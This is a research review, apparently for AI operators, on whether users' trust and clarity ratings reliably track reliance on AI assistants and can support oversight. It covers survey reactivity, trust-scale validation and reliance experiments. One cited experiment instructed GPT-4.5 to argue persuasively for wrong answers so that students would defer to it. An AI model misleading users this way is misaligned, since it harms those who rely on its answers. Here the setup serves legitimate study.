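Wilding and colleagues pooled 94 tests covering about 116,000 people. The average effect of being asked about a behavior was 0.14 standard deviations. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 56 percent. Results varied a great deal, and chance does not explain roughly 73 percent of the variation between studies. Flossing changed a lot, for example, while drinking alcohol showed no clear change.

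There were also signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Smaller, less precise studies tended to report larger effects. A standard correction estimated that 20 tests were missing and reduced the average effect to 0.08.

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, included only randomized trials with health outcomes, some of which Wilding and colleagues had also counted. They estimated an overall effect of 0.06, but detected no effect in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

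| Studies | Tests | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilding and colleagues, all | 94 | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) |
| Higher or unclear risk of bias | 67 | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| Low risk of bias | 27 | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Satisfaction questions | 5 | 0.16 (0.002 to 0.32) |
| Online settings | 6 | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| Miles and colleagues, all | 43 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |
| Registered in advance | 6 | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |

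A reasonable starting guess is that an online survey about an AI product has an average effect near zero. This guess is uncertain because the registered trials concerned decisions people rarely face, such as bowel screening and organ donation. A user may decide whether to rely on an AI assistant minutes after rating it, and Wilding and colleagues found larger effects at shorter intervals. These averages also do not rule out trusting and distrusting users moving in opposite directions.

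### Ratings that seem to predict behavior

That pattern would also make a survey look more useful than it is. Suppose that, without a survey, users who trust an assistant follow 70 percent of its suggestions and users who don't follow 50 percent. Asking about trust raises the first figure to 78 and lowers the second to 42. If the two groups are equally large, average reliance stays at 60 percent, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 36. Trust then appears to predict reliance much better than it does among users who weren't asked.

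Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz tested for this kind of inflation in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), using three large field studies of consumers' purchase intentions. Nobody knows the intentions of people who weren't surveyed, so the researchers used the surveyed group to work out how background data predicted intentions, then applied the same formula to both groups. The correlation between these estimated intentions and later purchases was on average 58 percent greater among surveyed consumers. At that rate, a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as about 0.47.

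The inflation may well be smaller for trust ratings, because a trust rating is not a plan to act. Still, an operator checking whether its trust score predicts reliance can usually use only data from people who gave a score, and being asked may have changed how those people behave.

### Repeated surveys

Monitoring usually involves asking users the same questions repeatedly, which can lead to panel conditioning, a change in people's answers or behavior caused by taking part in earlier rounds of the same survey. Sometimes people's attitudes or behavior really change. For example, a person who must rate an assistant every Friday may start noticing its mistakes during the week. In other cases, only the answers change. A user who discovers that a low rating opens a long comment form may start giving higher ratings to avoid it, even though her opinion of the assistant hasn't improved. The operator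 then sees ratings rise but can't tell from the survey why.

The usual check for conditioning compares long-standing participants with new recruits who answer the same question in the same week. If the long-standing participants average 5.6 and the recruits 5.1, conditioning could explain the gap, but so could dropout, since people who dislike a product tend to stop using it and stop answering. An operator can remove most of that ambiguity by randomly assigning users at the start to get the question either weekly or only at the end, and then following up with everyone in both groups.

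Trials of frequent questioning are rare. Miles and colleagues' analysis includes one in which 92 young women in the United States gave weekly interviews about pregnancy and contraception for a year, while 94 others were interviewed only at the beginning and end. Across the seven interview trials analyzed, including this one, the average effect on behavior was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. This suggests that weekly questions don't always change behavior, at least on a subject people already think about.

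### Evidence on trust in AI

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigned people to be asked or not asked about their trust in an AI system and then compared how the two groups used it. There also appears to be none that varied how often people were asked.

Trust studies used to take one rating at the start of an experiment and another at the end, as *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes, but recent work tracks trust throughout the interaction. Each time participants are asked to rate their trust, the question itself can affect it. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) let participants decide when to rate a robot. If a robot behaves erratically and then completes its task, a rating given partway through can capture a drop in trust that a survey at the end may miss. Voluntary ratings also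 interrupt people less, but people probably give them when something has surprised them, so the average doesn't reflect their trust at an ordinary moment. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chatbots have the same limitation.

The closest experiment on AI advice changed what happened after users rated their trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made decisions with recommendations from an AI system. In one condition, whenever a user's trust was above 8 out of 10, the user had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before deciding. The pause reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. A trust prompt also interrupts users, so it might make trusting users more careful too. But the experiment didn't test the effect of asking for a rating, and users can dismiss a pop-up in one second. Giving a high rating might just as easily make them keep trusting the system.

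### A randomized test for reactivity

An operator can test whether asking about trust changes users' behavior by randomly choosing who gets the question and logging both groups in the same way. It has to measure reliance on correct and wrong answers separately. Suppose that users who never see the question act on 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. If the question makes users more discerning, those figures might be 79 and 30 percent. If it makes them suspicious of everything, they might be 70 and 30 percent, and if it makes them more committed to the system, 85 and 46 percent. Total usage would fall in both of the first two cases, so to tell those cases apart, the operator needs experts to check a sample of answers from each group.

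The comparison must include everyone assigned to get the question, whether or not they answered, to avoid the flaw in the financial services experiment. This makes the effect harder to detect when few people reply. Suppose answering changed some behavior by ten percentage points and 2.6 percent of people replied, which is roughly the rate the IRS expects for its chatbots. The invited and uninvited groups would then differ by only about a quarter of a point. If half of users showed the behavior without being asked, detecting that difference reliably would take around 580,000 people in each group. With a 60 percent response rate, the difference would be six points, and each group would need only about 1,100 people. A survey that almost everyone ignores can hardly change how the public uses a chatbot, though it may change the few people whose ratings the operator sees, while a prompt that users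 must answer before continuing could change nearly every user.

Adding a third group that gets an equally long question about something else, such as the page layout, would show whether an effect comes from the interruption or from being asked about trust. Asking everyone about trust once at the end would show whether the earlier questions also changed the ratings. To see whether trusting and distrusting users diverge, the operator can ask everyone once at the beginning and then randomize who gets further prompts. This design measures only the effect of the additional questions, since everyone has already answered one. The system must also treat the groups alike, because if it adapts its answers to the ratings it receives, the groups will soon be using systems that behave differently.

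Reactivity can also distort tests of other changes. Suppose an operator adds a warning label to uncertain answers and asks everyone in the trial about trust. The question may make people read the label. To check, the operator can use a Solomon four-group design, which randomly assigns half of users to get the label and, independently, half to get the question. Suppose the label cuts reliance on wrong answers from 38 to 28 percent among users who get the question, but only from 40 to 36 percent among those who don't. A trial that surveyed everyone would show a ten-point reduction, but the label would reduce reliance by only four points after release, when users aren't surveyed.

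## Validation studies of trust questionnaires

A trust rating can be biased and still be useful if it rises and falls with something an overseer cares about. Researchers check this by validating the questionnaire, which means testing it before anyone relies on its scores. The main validation studies of AI trust questionnaires used paid online participants, most of whom rated a system they had only watched or read about. These studies did not test clarity ratings or thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings.

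### What a validation study tests

Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to different items agree. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, normally falls between 0 and 1. If all items vary equally, it depends only on the number of items *k* and the average correlation between them, *r*:

*alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

Five items with an average correlation of 0.5 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, and ten such items give 0.91, so researchers can raise alpha just by adding similar items.

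Factor structure describes which answers go together. If a single attitude drives all the answers, one factor is enough to explain the correlations between them. If some answers correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with the rest, two factors fit better, and one average score may mix two different attitudes.

Researchers test sensitivity by showing people a good or a bad system and checking whether the ratings differ. They test criterion validity by checking whether the ratings predict an outcome, usually reliance. A single question, such as the federal trust statement or a thumb icon, has no internal consistency to test, but an operator can still test it in both of these ways.

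### Why consistent answers can share a bias

A high alpha doesn't rule out a bias that affects every item. If everyone rates a system 0.8 points too high on all the items, the correlations between items stay the same, and so does alpha.

If the bias differs between people, it raises alpha even though the scores measure trust less well. Suppose each of five items reflects trust and random error in equal parts. The items correlate at 0.5, alpha is 0.83, and trust accounts for 83 percent of the variation in people's average scores. Now suppose people also differ in how generously they rate things, by as much as they differ in trust. The correlation between items rises to 0.67 and alpha to 0.91, but trust now accounts for only 45 percent of the variation in average scores.

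Acquiescence could be one such bias, and it may be hard to separate from trust. *Who's a yea-sayer?* (Posten, 2022) found that people who habitually trust others tend to agree more with questionnaire items.

### The Jian scale

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it for automated systems in general. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". The other seven are supposed to express trust, such as "The system is reliable". To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the first five ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

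One of the seven trust items is "I am familiar with the system". A user who knows an assistant well, including its mistakes, could truthfully answer 7. Her trust score would be half a point higher than that of a newcomer who answered 1 and rated every other item the same.

The original evidence for the scale was limited. An expert review, the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation*, gives the 2000 paper by Jian and colleagues 46 percent on a checklist of good practice. Jian and colleagues did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. They tested single words and later turned them into statements, but it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

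Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the survey skews responses toward positive ratings. If an operator using it finds average trust of 5.2 out of 7, some of the distance above the midpoint may come from the survey itself. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used the survey unaltered.

### Trust and distrust as separate factors

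*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the scale with AI. Each of 1,485 US adults watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the AI worked well, and in the other it failed. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the failing one said that the sky is brown and that 50 is more than 5,000. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

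| Average rating (1–7) | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (seven items) | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust (five items) | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

Whether the AI worked well accounted for about 45 percent of all the variation in trust scores. The scale clearly passed this test of sensitivity, but the test was easy because it used errors that anyone could notice, such as a brown sky. Overseers worry most about errors that users can't see.

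Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.70, and a one-factor model fit badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that they wanted below 0.06, was 0.157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust still missed that target, at 0.103, but met the targets on two other measures of fit.

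Even the correlation of −0.70 probably overstates how strongly trust and distrust are opposed among users of a single product. It pools ratings of good and bad AI, and people on average trust the good AI more and distrust it less, which makes the correlation more negative. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

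Trust and distrust may be separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, and so scores high on both. A person who has never used a chatbot may score low on both because they have no basis to judge. A single average, with the distrust items reverse-scored, would give these two people about the same score.

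Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors could also come from the wording. All the distrust items are negative, so people who misread negative statements or agree with everything would produce two factors even if trust and distrust were exact opposites. The researchers counter that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. But a habit of picking high numbers would have the same effect, since it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones, so the study can't settle whether the two factors come from the wording.

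Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining the items into one score. An operator that follows this advice can still calculate the combined score later from the same 12 answers. Rewording the items is riskier. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated survey, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make them.

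### The three-item version

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) evaluated the Jian scale more favorably. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps choose a phone plan. One study varied how well the system performed, and the other varied its integrity, roughly whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions than for the worse ones, so a random reader of the better description would report more trust than a random reader of the worse one about 86 to 96 percent of the time.

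McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they kept the single score, partly because its alpha was 0.94. That is a weak reason, because alpha can be high even when the items measure two factors. Suppose that, after the distrust items are reverse-scored, items of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and trust items correlate with distrust items at 0.5. The two factors then correlate at only about 0.71, yet alpha for all 12 items is 0.95.

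Twelve items are too many to ask in the middle of a task, so the researchers built a three-item version. It asks people how confident they are in the AI assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. The researchers chose items that closely tracked the full scale and people's intentions to use the system, then tested them in two new studies with 182 and 180 people. Alpha was 0.97, which implies that the items correlated at more than 0.9 on average and asked nearly the same question.

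The short version detected differences in both performance and integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity. An operator could therefore use it to notice that trust has fallen, but would need other questions to find out why. All three items are worded favorably, so the score does not correct for respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

Both versions predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. In the performance study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the short version had intentions 0.75 standard deviations stronger, holding other variables constant. For the full scale, the figure was 0.83. These figures probably overstate the link with behavior. People rated their intentions right after their trust, both on seven-point scales, so a habit of rating generously would raise both scores. McGrath and colleagues call for tests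 against actual behavior.

The favorable and unfavorable findings on the Jian scale are compatible. A constant upward skew cancels out in comparisons, so the scale can still distinguish a good system from a terrible one. It can also predict intentions even though it averages two attitudes that an operator would want to see separately. The evidence supports using the scale to detect a large change in trust, provided the skew stays constant, but not treating any particular score as proof that trust is high enough.

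### Benevolence and integrity

According to an influential theory, people base trust on competence, benevolence and integrity. In an AI assistant, low benevolence might mean steering users toward products they don't need, and low integrity might mean making false statements. An overseer would like to know which of these problems users suspect.

Trust questionnaires may not be able to distinguish perceived benevolence from perceived integrity. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) gave 403 US adults an 11-item scale designed to measure both qualities as well as competence. After allowing for random error, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so respondents barely distinguished them. The researchers merged the two into one factor, "human-like trust", and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

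The participants had little basis for a finer distinction, because they rated a new chatbot after reading one paragraph about it and before talking to it. People who had used an assistant for months might do better. But *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) developed a different scale that also has a single factor for benevolence and integrity. A dashboard that reported the two separately could easily show the same result twice.

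The distinction between human-like and functionality trust was more useful. Liu and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese. Human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations higher among those told it was American, while functionality trust was the same. Both groups then talked to the same model, GPT-4o. An operator who saw a similar gap in human-like trust between two products might look for a technical difference that didn't exist.

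### Correlations with reliance on AI advice

The criterion used to validate a trust scale is often just another questionnaire. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, for example, reports good criterion validity based on correlations such as 0.57 with technology acceptance.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, compared trust with a decision. GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate items, and an automated statistical selection kept 28. Ten experts then rated these for relevance, which left five items for trust and five for distrust.

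To validate the scale, the researchers gave each of 385 UK adults a description of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, read advice from an AI model, and chose again. Participants showed reliance by switching to the AI's recommendation, so only the 146 whose first choice differed from it could do so.

| Measure | Correlation with reliance (95% interval) | Shared variance |
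|---|---|---|
| New scale, trust items | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) | 12% |
| New scale, distrust items | −0.19 (−0.34 to −0.02) | 4% |
| Jian scale | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39) | 6% |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.23) | 0.5% |

Kopka and colleagues had reported the first correlation as 0.37 in their December 2025 preprint. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common, which is about 14 percent here. The rest reflects everything else that affects the decision, such as what people already know about the symptoms.

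A correlation of 0.37 explains only about 14 percent of the variance, but it can reflect a large difference between groups. If half of the participants trusted the advice and half followed it, 68.5 percent of those who trusted it would have followed it, compared with 31.5 percent of the others. Predictions of each person's behavior based on trust would still be wrong nearly a third of the time.

The trust items had an alpha of 0.94, so random error in them can't explain why the correlation is so modest. Reliance was measured by a single choice, which is weak evidence of how someone usually treats AI advice. Trust ratings were also bunched toward the top of the scale, which makes it harder to tell trusting people apart. Both problems could hide a stronger link. The order of the questions could instead have inflated the correlation, because participants rated their trust after their final choice,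 and those who had just followed the AI had a reason to say they trusted it.

The new scale's advantage over the Jian scale could be due to chance, given how much the intervals overlap. Length seems to matter little, since a version with two trust items also correlated with reliance at 0.35. People's stated trust in technology in general barely predicted what they would do with this advice.

Kopka and colleagues counted any switch to the AI's recommendation as reliance, whether or not the recommendation was right. Even a perfect correlation between trust scores and reliance would therefore not show that trust was calibrated, since people might follow bad advice as readily as good if they trusted it. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) treats the Jian scale and its short version as measures of belief, which give no direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly.

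## Experiments comparing stated trust with reliance on AI advice

Kopka and colleagues measured reliance with a single decision per person. Most experiments use a series of decisions and include some wrong advice, so researchers can see whether people who report more trust follow the AI more often, and whether they also follow it when it is wrong. These experiments measured trust with questionnaires, mostly among paid online participants or students. None tested thumbs-up ratings, so the results apply to feedback buttons only if users click them to express trust.

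### Measures of reliance

In the standard design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. After a series of such questions, the person rates their trust in the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had people decide before seeing the advice. Showing the advice immediately is closer to how people use a chatbot, but then researchers can't tell what they would have answered without it.

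The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch rate covers only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, and is the share in which they changed to its answer. If *m* is the share of first answers that already match the AI's, *s* is the switch rate, and people keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, then:

*agreement rate = m + (1 − m)s*

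A person can agree with an AI 80 percent of the time without relying on it, if their initial answers match the AI's that often and they never switch. Another person can reach the same agreement rate by relying on the AI, if their initial answers match half the time and they switch to the AI's answer in 60 percent of the other cases.

Overreliance is the rate at which people accept wrong advice, and underreliance is the rate at which they reject correct advice. Studies calculate these rates differently. *Adjust for Trust* counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, while other studies count all wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives a user wrong advice ten times. In four of those cases she had already made the same mistake and keeps her answer, and in three of the other six she switches to the AI's answer. Her overreliance is 70 percent if all ten cases count and 50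 percent if only those six do.

### Equal trust with unequal overreliance

Neither a trust rating nor an agreement rate shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. In this hypothetical example, two groups answer questions with two options each, and the AI is right 70 percent of the time:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Agreement rate | 74% | 74% |
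| Correct advice accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 25% |
| Correct final answers | 68% | 89% |

An overseer who saw only the first two rows would think the groups were using the AI equally well.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can understand, such as time pressure in an email, and bases its prediction only on those. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw the features it had detected. One group could edit those features. For each person who had help, the AI was right about eight emails and wrong about two.

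People who saw only the AI's verdicts accepted 45 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 32 percent among people who also saw the features but couldn't edit them. This difference only just reached statistical significance. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, though that doesn't prove it was equal. A second study, in which 342 people identified sparrows in photographs, found no significant difference when the AI was wrong.

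The second study also suggests that people who use an AI more effectively can rate it lower. People who edited the features at least once classified 86 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 79 percent among people who saw only the verdict. But they agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice, with a median rating of 4 against 5. Editing was optional, and about a third of their group never did it, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Still, an operator relying on that rating could have withdrawn the version that helped its active users most.

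### Reported trust in two workflows

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared people who decided before seeing an AI's advice with people who saw it immediately. The 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of them. Participants learned whether predictions were right only at the end, after rating their trust on a modified version of an established questionnaire.

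Trust correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.35) and, among people who decided first, at 0.25 with the switch rate. It accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in either measure. The two reliance measures correlated at 0.70 with each other, so the weak correlation with trust isn't due to an unusual choice of measure.

Average trust also did not reflect a change in overreliance. Deciding first increased the odds of accepting wrong advice by nearly 60 percent, whether or not the AI explained its predictions. That increase would raise an acceptance rate of 40 percent to about 51 percent. With explanations, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 among people who decided first and 3.09 among the others. Without explanations, it was 3.20 and 3.25. An operator who compared the two workflows without explanations by trust alone would have missed the rise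 in overreliance.

Comparing stated trust between types of user can also mislead. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but accepted as much of its advice as everyone else. A university might wrongly conclude from their low ratings that they were being cautious.

### Pooled and within-group correlations

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a stronger link between stated trust and reliance in a fact-checking task, but some of their published figures conflict. For each of eight claims, 208 participants saw an AI's verdict and chose whether to use it or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Afterward, all participants rated ten statements about trust, giving a total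 score between 10 and 50.

Across all participants, trust correlated at 0.425 with how often people used the AI's verdict, but the reported correlations within the three groups were negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

Such a reversal is possible in principle because a pooled correlation also reflects differences between groups, as it did with the videos of good and bad AI. Suppose three users of a weak AI rate their trust at 2, 3 and 4 and follow 50, 45 and 40 percent of its advice, while three users of a strong AI rate their trust at 5, 6 and 7 and follow 80, 75 and 70 percent. Within each group, the people who trust more follow less, but the correlation across all six users is about 0.72 because users both trust the strong AI more and follow it more. An operator who combined ratings from several products could therefore get a high correlation even if the ratings didn't help predict reliance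 among users of any one product.

Differences between the three groups can't explain the fact-checking result, because the groups were too similar. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0, and they used the verdict for 52, 58 and 54 percent of the claims. To turn within-group correlations averaging −0.29 into a pooled correlation of +0.425, differences between the groups would have to account for roughly half of the variation in both measures. They accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in use of the verdict and 1 percent or less of the variation in trust, so the pooled correlation should have been close to the within-group average.

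At least one of the figures must therefore be wrong, most likely because of a labeling error. The study also reports a correlation of −0.29 between trust and use of the evidence, which is exactly the average of the three negative figures, so those figures may describe use of the evidence instead of agreement with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers no independent confirmation because it repeats the same numbers, though it calls the trust scale "subjective reliance". Until someone reanalyzes the data, the negative correlations are poor evidence that people who report more trust in AI follow it less.

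More important for oversight, people who trusted the AI more said they had based fewer of their decisions on the documents and more on the AI's explanations. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If high trust means less checking, a rise in trust could leave fewer users able to notice mistakes. But people who read the documents may also have lost trust because they found errors. Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. The overall correlation combines correct and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its errors. The correlation Kopka and colleagues reported has the same limitation.

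### When trust differs but behavior does not

Large differences in trust can also have no visible effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision, so it involved real money. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or got no advice. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

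Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average and the human advisers' at 4.35. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would exceed a randomly chosen rating of a human about three times in four. Participants also said the AI had changed their minds somewhat more than the human advisers had. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

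This is weaker evidence against trust ratings than it looks. When advisers named an amount, the AI and the humans both suggested about £36 on average, so following either would have led to a similar donation. Many participants had also already made up their minds, since the amount they planned to give strongly predicted the amount they chose. Because there was no correct amount to donate, the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI too much. But it does show that a higher trust rating isn't proof of greater influence.

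Stated trust can predict little when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025), *Does Trust Even Matter?*, 444 people rated their trust in autonomous vehicles, and 72 of them later came to a laboratory and chose between a ride in one and a ride with a human driver. Whatever trust they had reported, 97 percent chose the autonomous vehicle, and only about two people chose differently. The researchers point to curiosity and the immediate situation as explanations, so the result may not apply to someone choosing a ride home every night. The study also tested a choice of vehicle rather than a response to advice.

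### Whether trust should predict reliance

Defenders of self-report can reply that reliance is the wrong standard for judging it. Reliance also depends on the stakes, how confident people are in their own answer and whether they have an alternative, so a mismatch like that of the driver with the navigation app doesn't make a rating false. If trust and reliance always matched, operators could infer trust from usage logs and wouldn't need to ask users about it. Spillner and colleagues likewise conclude that trust and reliance are distinct and recommend measuring both.

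The correlation is also weak partly because the measures of behavior are noisy. Judging from the average rates in Spillner and colleagues' study, the AI contradicted a typical participant only about six times. With so few choices per person, chance would account for nearly half the variation in switch rates. Correcting for this raises the correlation with trust from 0.25 to about 0.34, which is still modest but closer to the fact-checking result.

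The best case for self-report comes from *Adjust for Trust*, in which a single question identified when doctors were more likely to accept an AI's wrong diagnoses or reject its correct ones. Participants made 30 decisions, learned the correct answer after each one and then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The researchers compared each rating with the next decision, so people couldn't adjust their rating to justify a choice they had just made. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

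The researchers also tried to estimate trust from records of the interactions alone, but could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Asking people therefore provided information missing from those records. But few chatbot users learn right away whether each answer was correct, so their trust ratings may depend much less on the system's performance. Doctors who reported high trust may also have been worse at diagnosis, which would partly explain why they accepted more errors.

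Raees and Papangelis accept that trust and reliance differ, but object that ratings can't show whether reliance is appropriate. A person may report high trust just because the AI agrees with them. This objection applies to using trust scores as proof that people are handling advice well, but not to using them to learn how people feel about a system. Those feelings may matter in their own right if distrust keeps people from using a service they need.

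### Whether trust falls when a system gets worse

The correlation between trust and reliance across users is largely irrelevant to monitoring, which depends on whether ratings change when the assistant's performance does. Suppose cautious users rate an assistant 3 and trusting users rate it 6, and both ratings fall by a point when its accuracy drops. The ratings would give good warning of the drop even if they didn't predict who followed the advice. In another product, trusting users might follow far more advice than cautious ones, but if nobody's rating changed after a bad update, the ratings would predict reliance without revealing the problem.

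Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to testing this. Students answered reasoning questions with two options and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, so the researchers could see how often students switched to its answer. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. Afterward, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the AI in a real situation and how often it had been wrong.

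| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | | | |
| Would follow its advice (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often it was wrong (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gave way in the fifth conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Without feedback** | | | |
| Would follow its advice (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gave way in the fifth conversation | 90% | 88% | 89% |

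With feedback, students rated an adviser that was always wrong clearly lower. But one that was wrong half the time scored only 0.2 points below one that was always right, even though students had just seen its mistakes. Without feedback, students gave the same ratings to an adviser that was wrong half the time and one that was always wrong, and deferred to all three advisers almost equally often. A third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, confirmed the effect of feedback on behavior. When students who got feedback talked with the AI, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67 percent of them and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which did not differ significantly.

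Without feedback, the ratings were somewhat more informative than the behavior. Students noticed that the unreliable advisers had made more mistakes, but deferred to them just as often. The difference in rated willingness to follow the advice, 4.5 against 3.9, was not significant, but the groups had only 35 to 50 people each. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, reliably detecting a gap of 0.6 points would take about 100 people per group. A large operator might therefore detect a drop that this experiment missed.

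The experiment compared students who had different advisers, so it doesn't show how someone's rating would change if a familiar assistant got worse. Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Long-term users might keep trusting an assistant out of habit, or they might notice sooner that its answers had changed. The researchers also told the AI in the experiment to argue as persuasively as it could, which may have made its errors harder to notice than those from an ordinary decline in accuracy.

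In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants also reported less trust in an adviser when errors were present. The errors accounted for 12 percent of the variation in general trust, compared with 45 percent in the videos where a chatbot called the sky brown. Participants rated the adviser rather than the AI, so these ratings are only indirect evidence of how users would rate a failing assistant.

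An operator that wants to detect a decline in a system's accuracy would probably do better to ask users how often the system was wrong than whether they would follow its advice. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, when the adviser's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, responses to the first question changed by 1.6 points and responses to the second by only 0.2. But when students had no way to find out the correct answers, even their responses to the first question did not distinguish an adviser that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong.

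## Experiments comparing clarity ratings with actual understanding

Users who rate an answer's clarity are reporting on their own understanding. People often misjudge this, even though it seems easier to judge than how often an AI is wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes research in which learners were wrong about how much they had learned and which ways of learning work.

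Researchers check how far clarity ratings can be trusted by asking people how well they understood something and then testing them on it. Most of these experiments used rating scales and dealt with explanations of an AI's prediction, such as why it predicted that a borrower would default. Only a few used text written by a chatbot, and none used thumbs-up buttons. People also overrate their understanding of subjects unrelated to AI, so they probably do the same when rating chatbot answers, though the size of the error may differ.

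### Tests of understanding

One test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people see a new case and predict what the system will do. Another is counterfactual simulation, in which they see a case and the system's output, then predict what the output would be if one detail of the case were different. For example, they might be told that an AI rejected a loan applicant with a missed payment on record, and asked whether it would still reject her without the missed payment. Someone who can reliably answer such questions knows something about what the system's decisions depend on.

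Researchers can also check whether people spot the system's errors, which overlaps with measuring how much they rely on wrong advice. For a chatbot's answers, the most direct test of understanding is usually to ask users questions about the content, preferably some time after they read it. For example, researchers could ask someone who has read about a tax deduction which of three invented taxpayers qualify for it.

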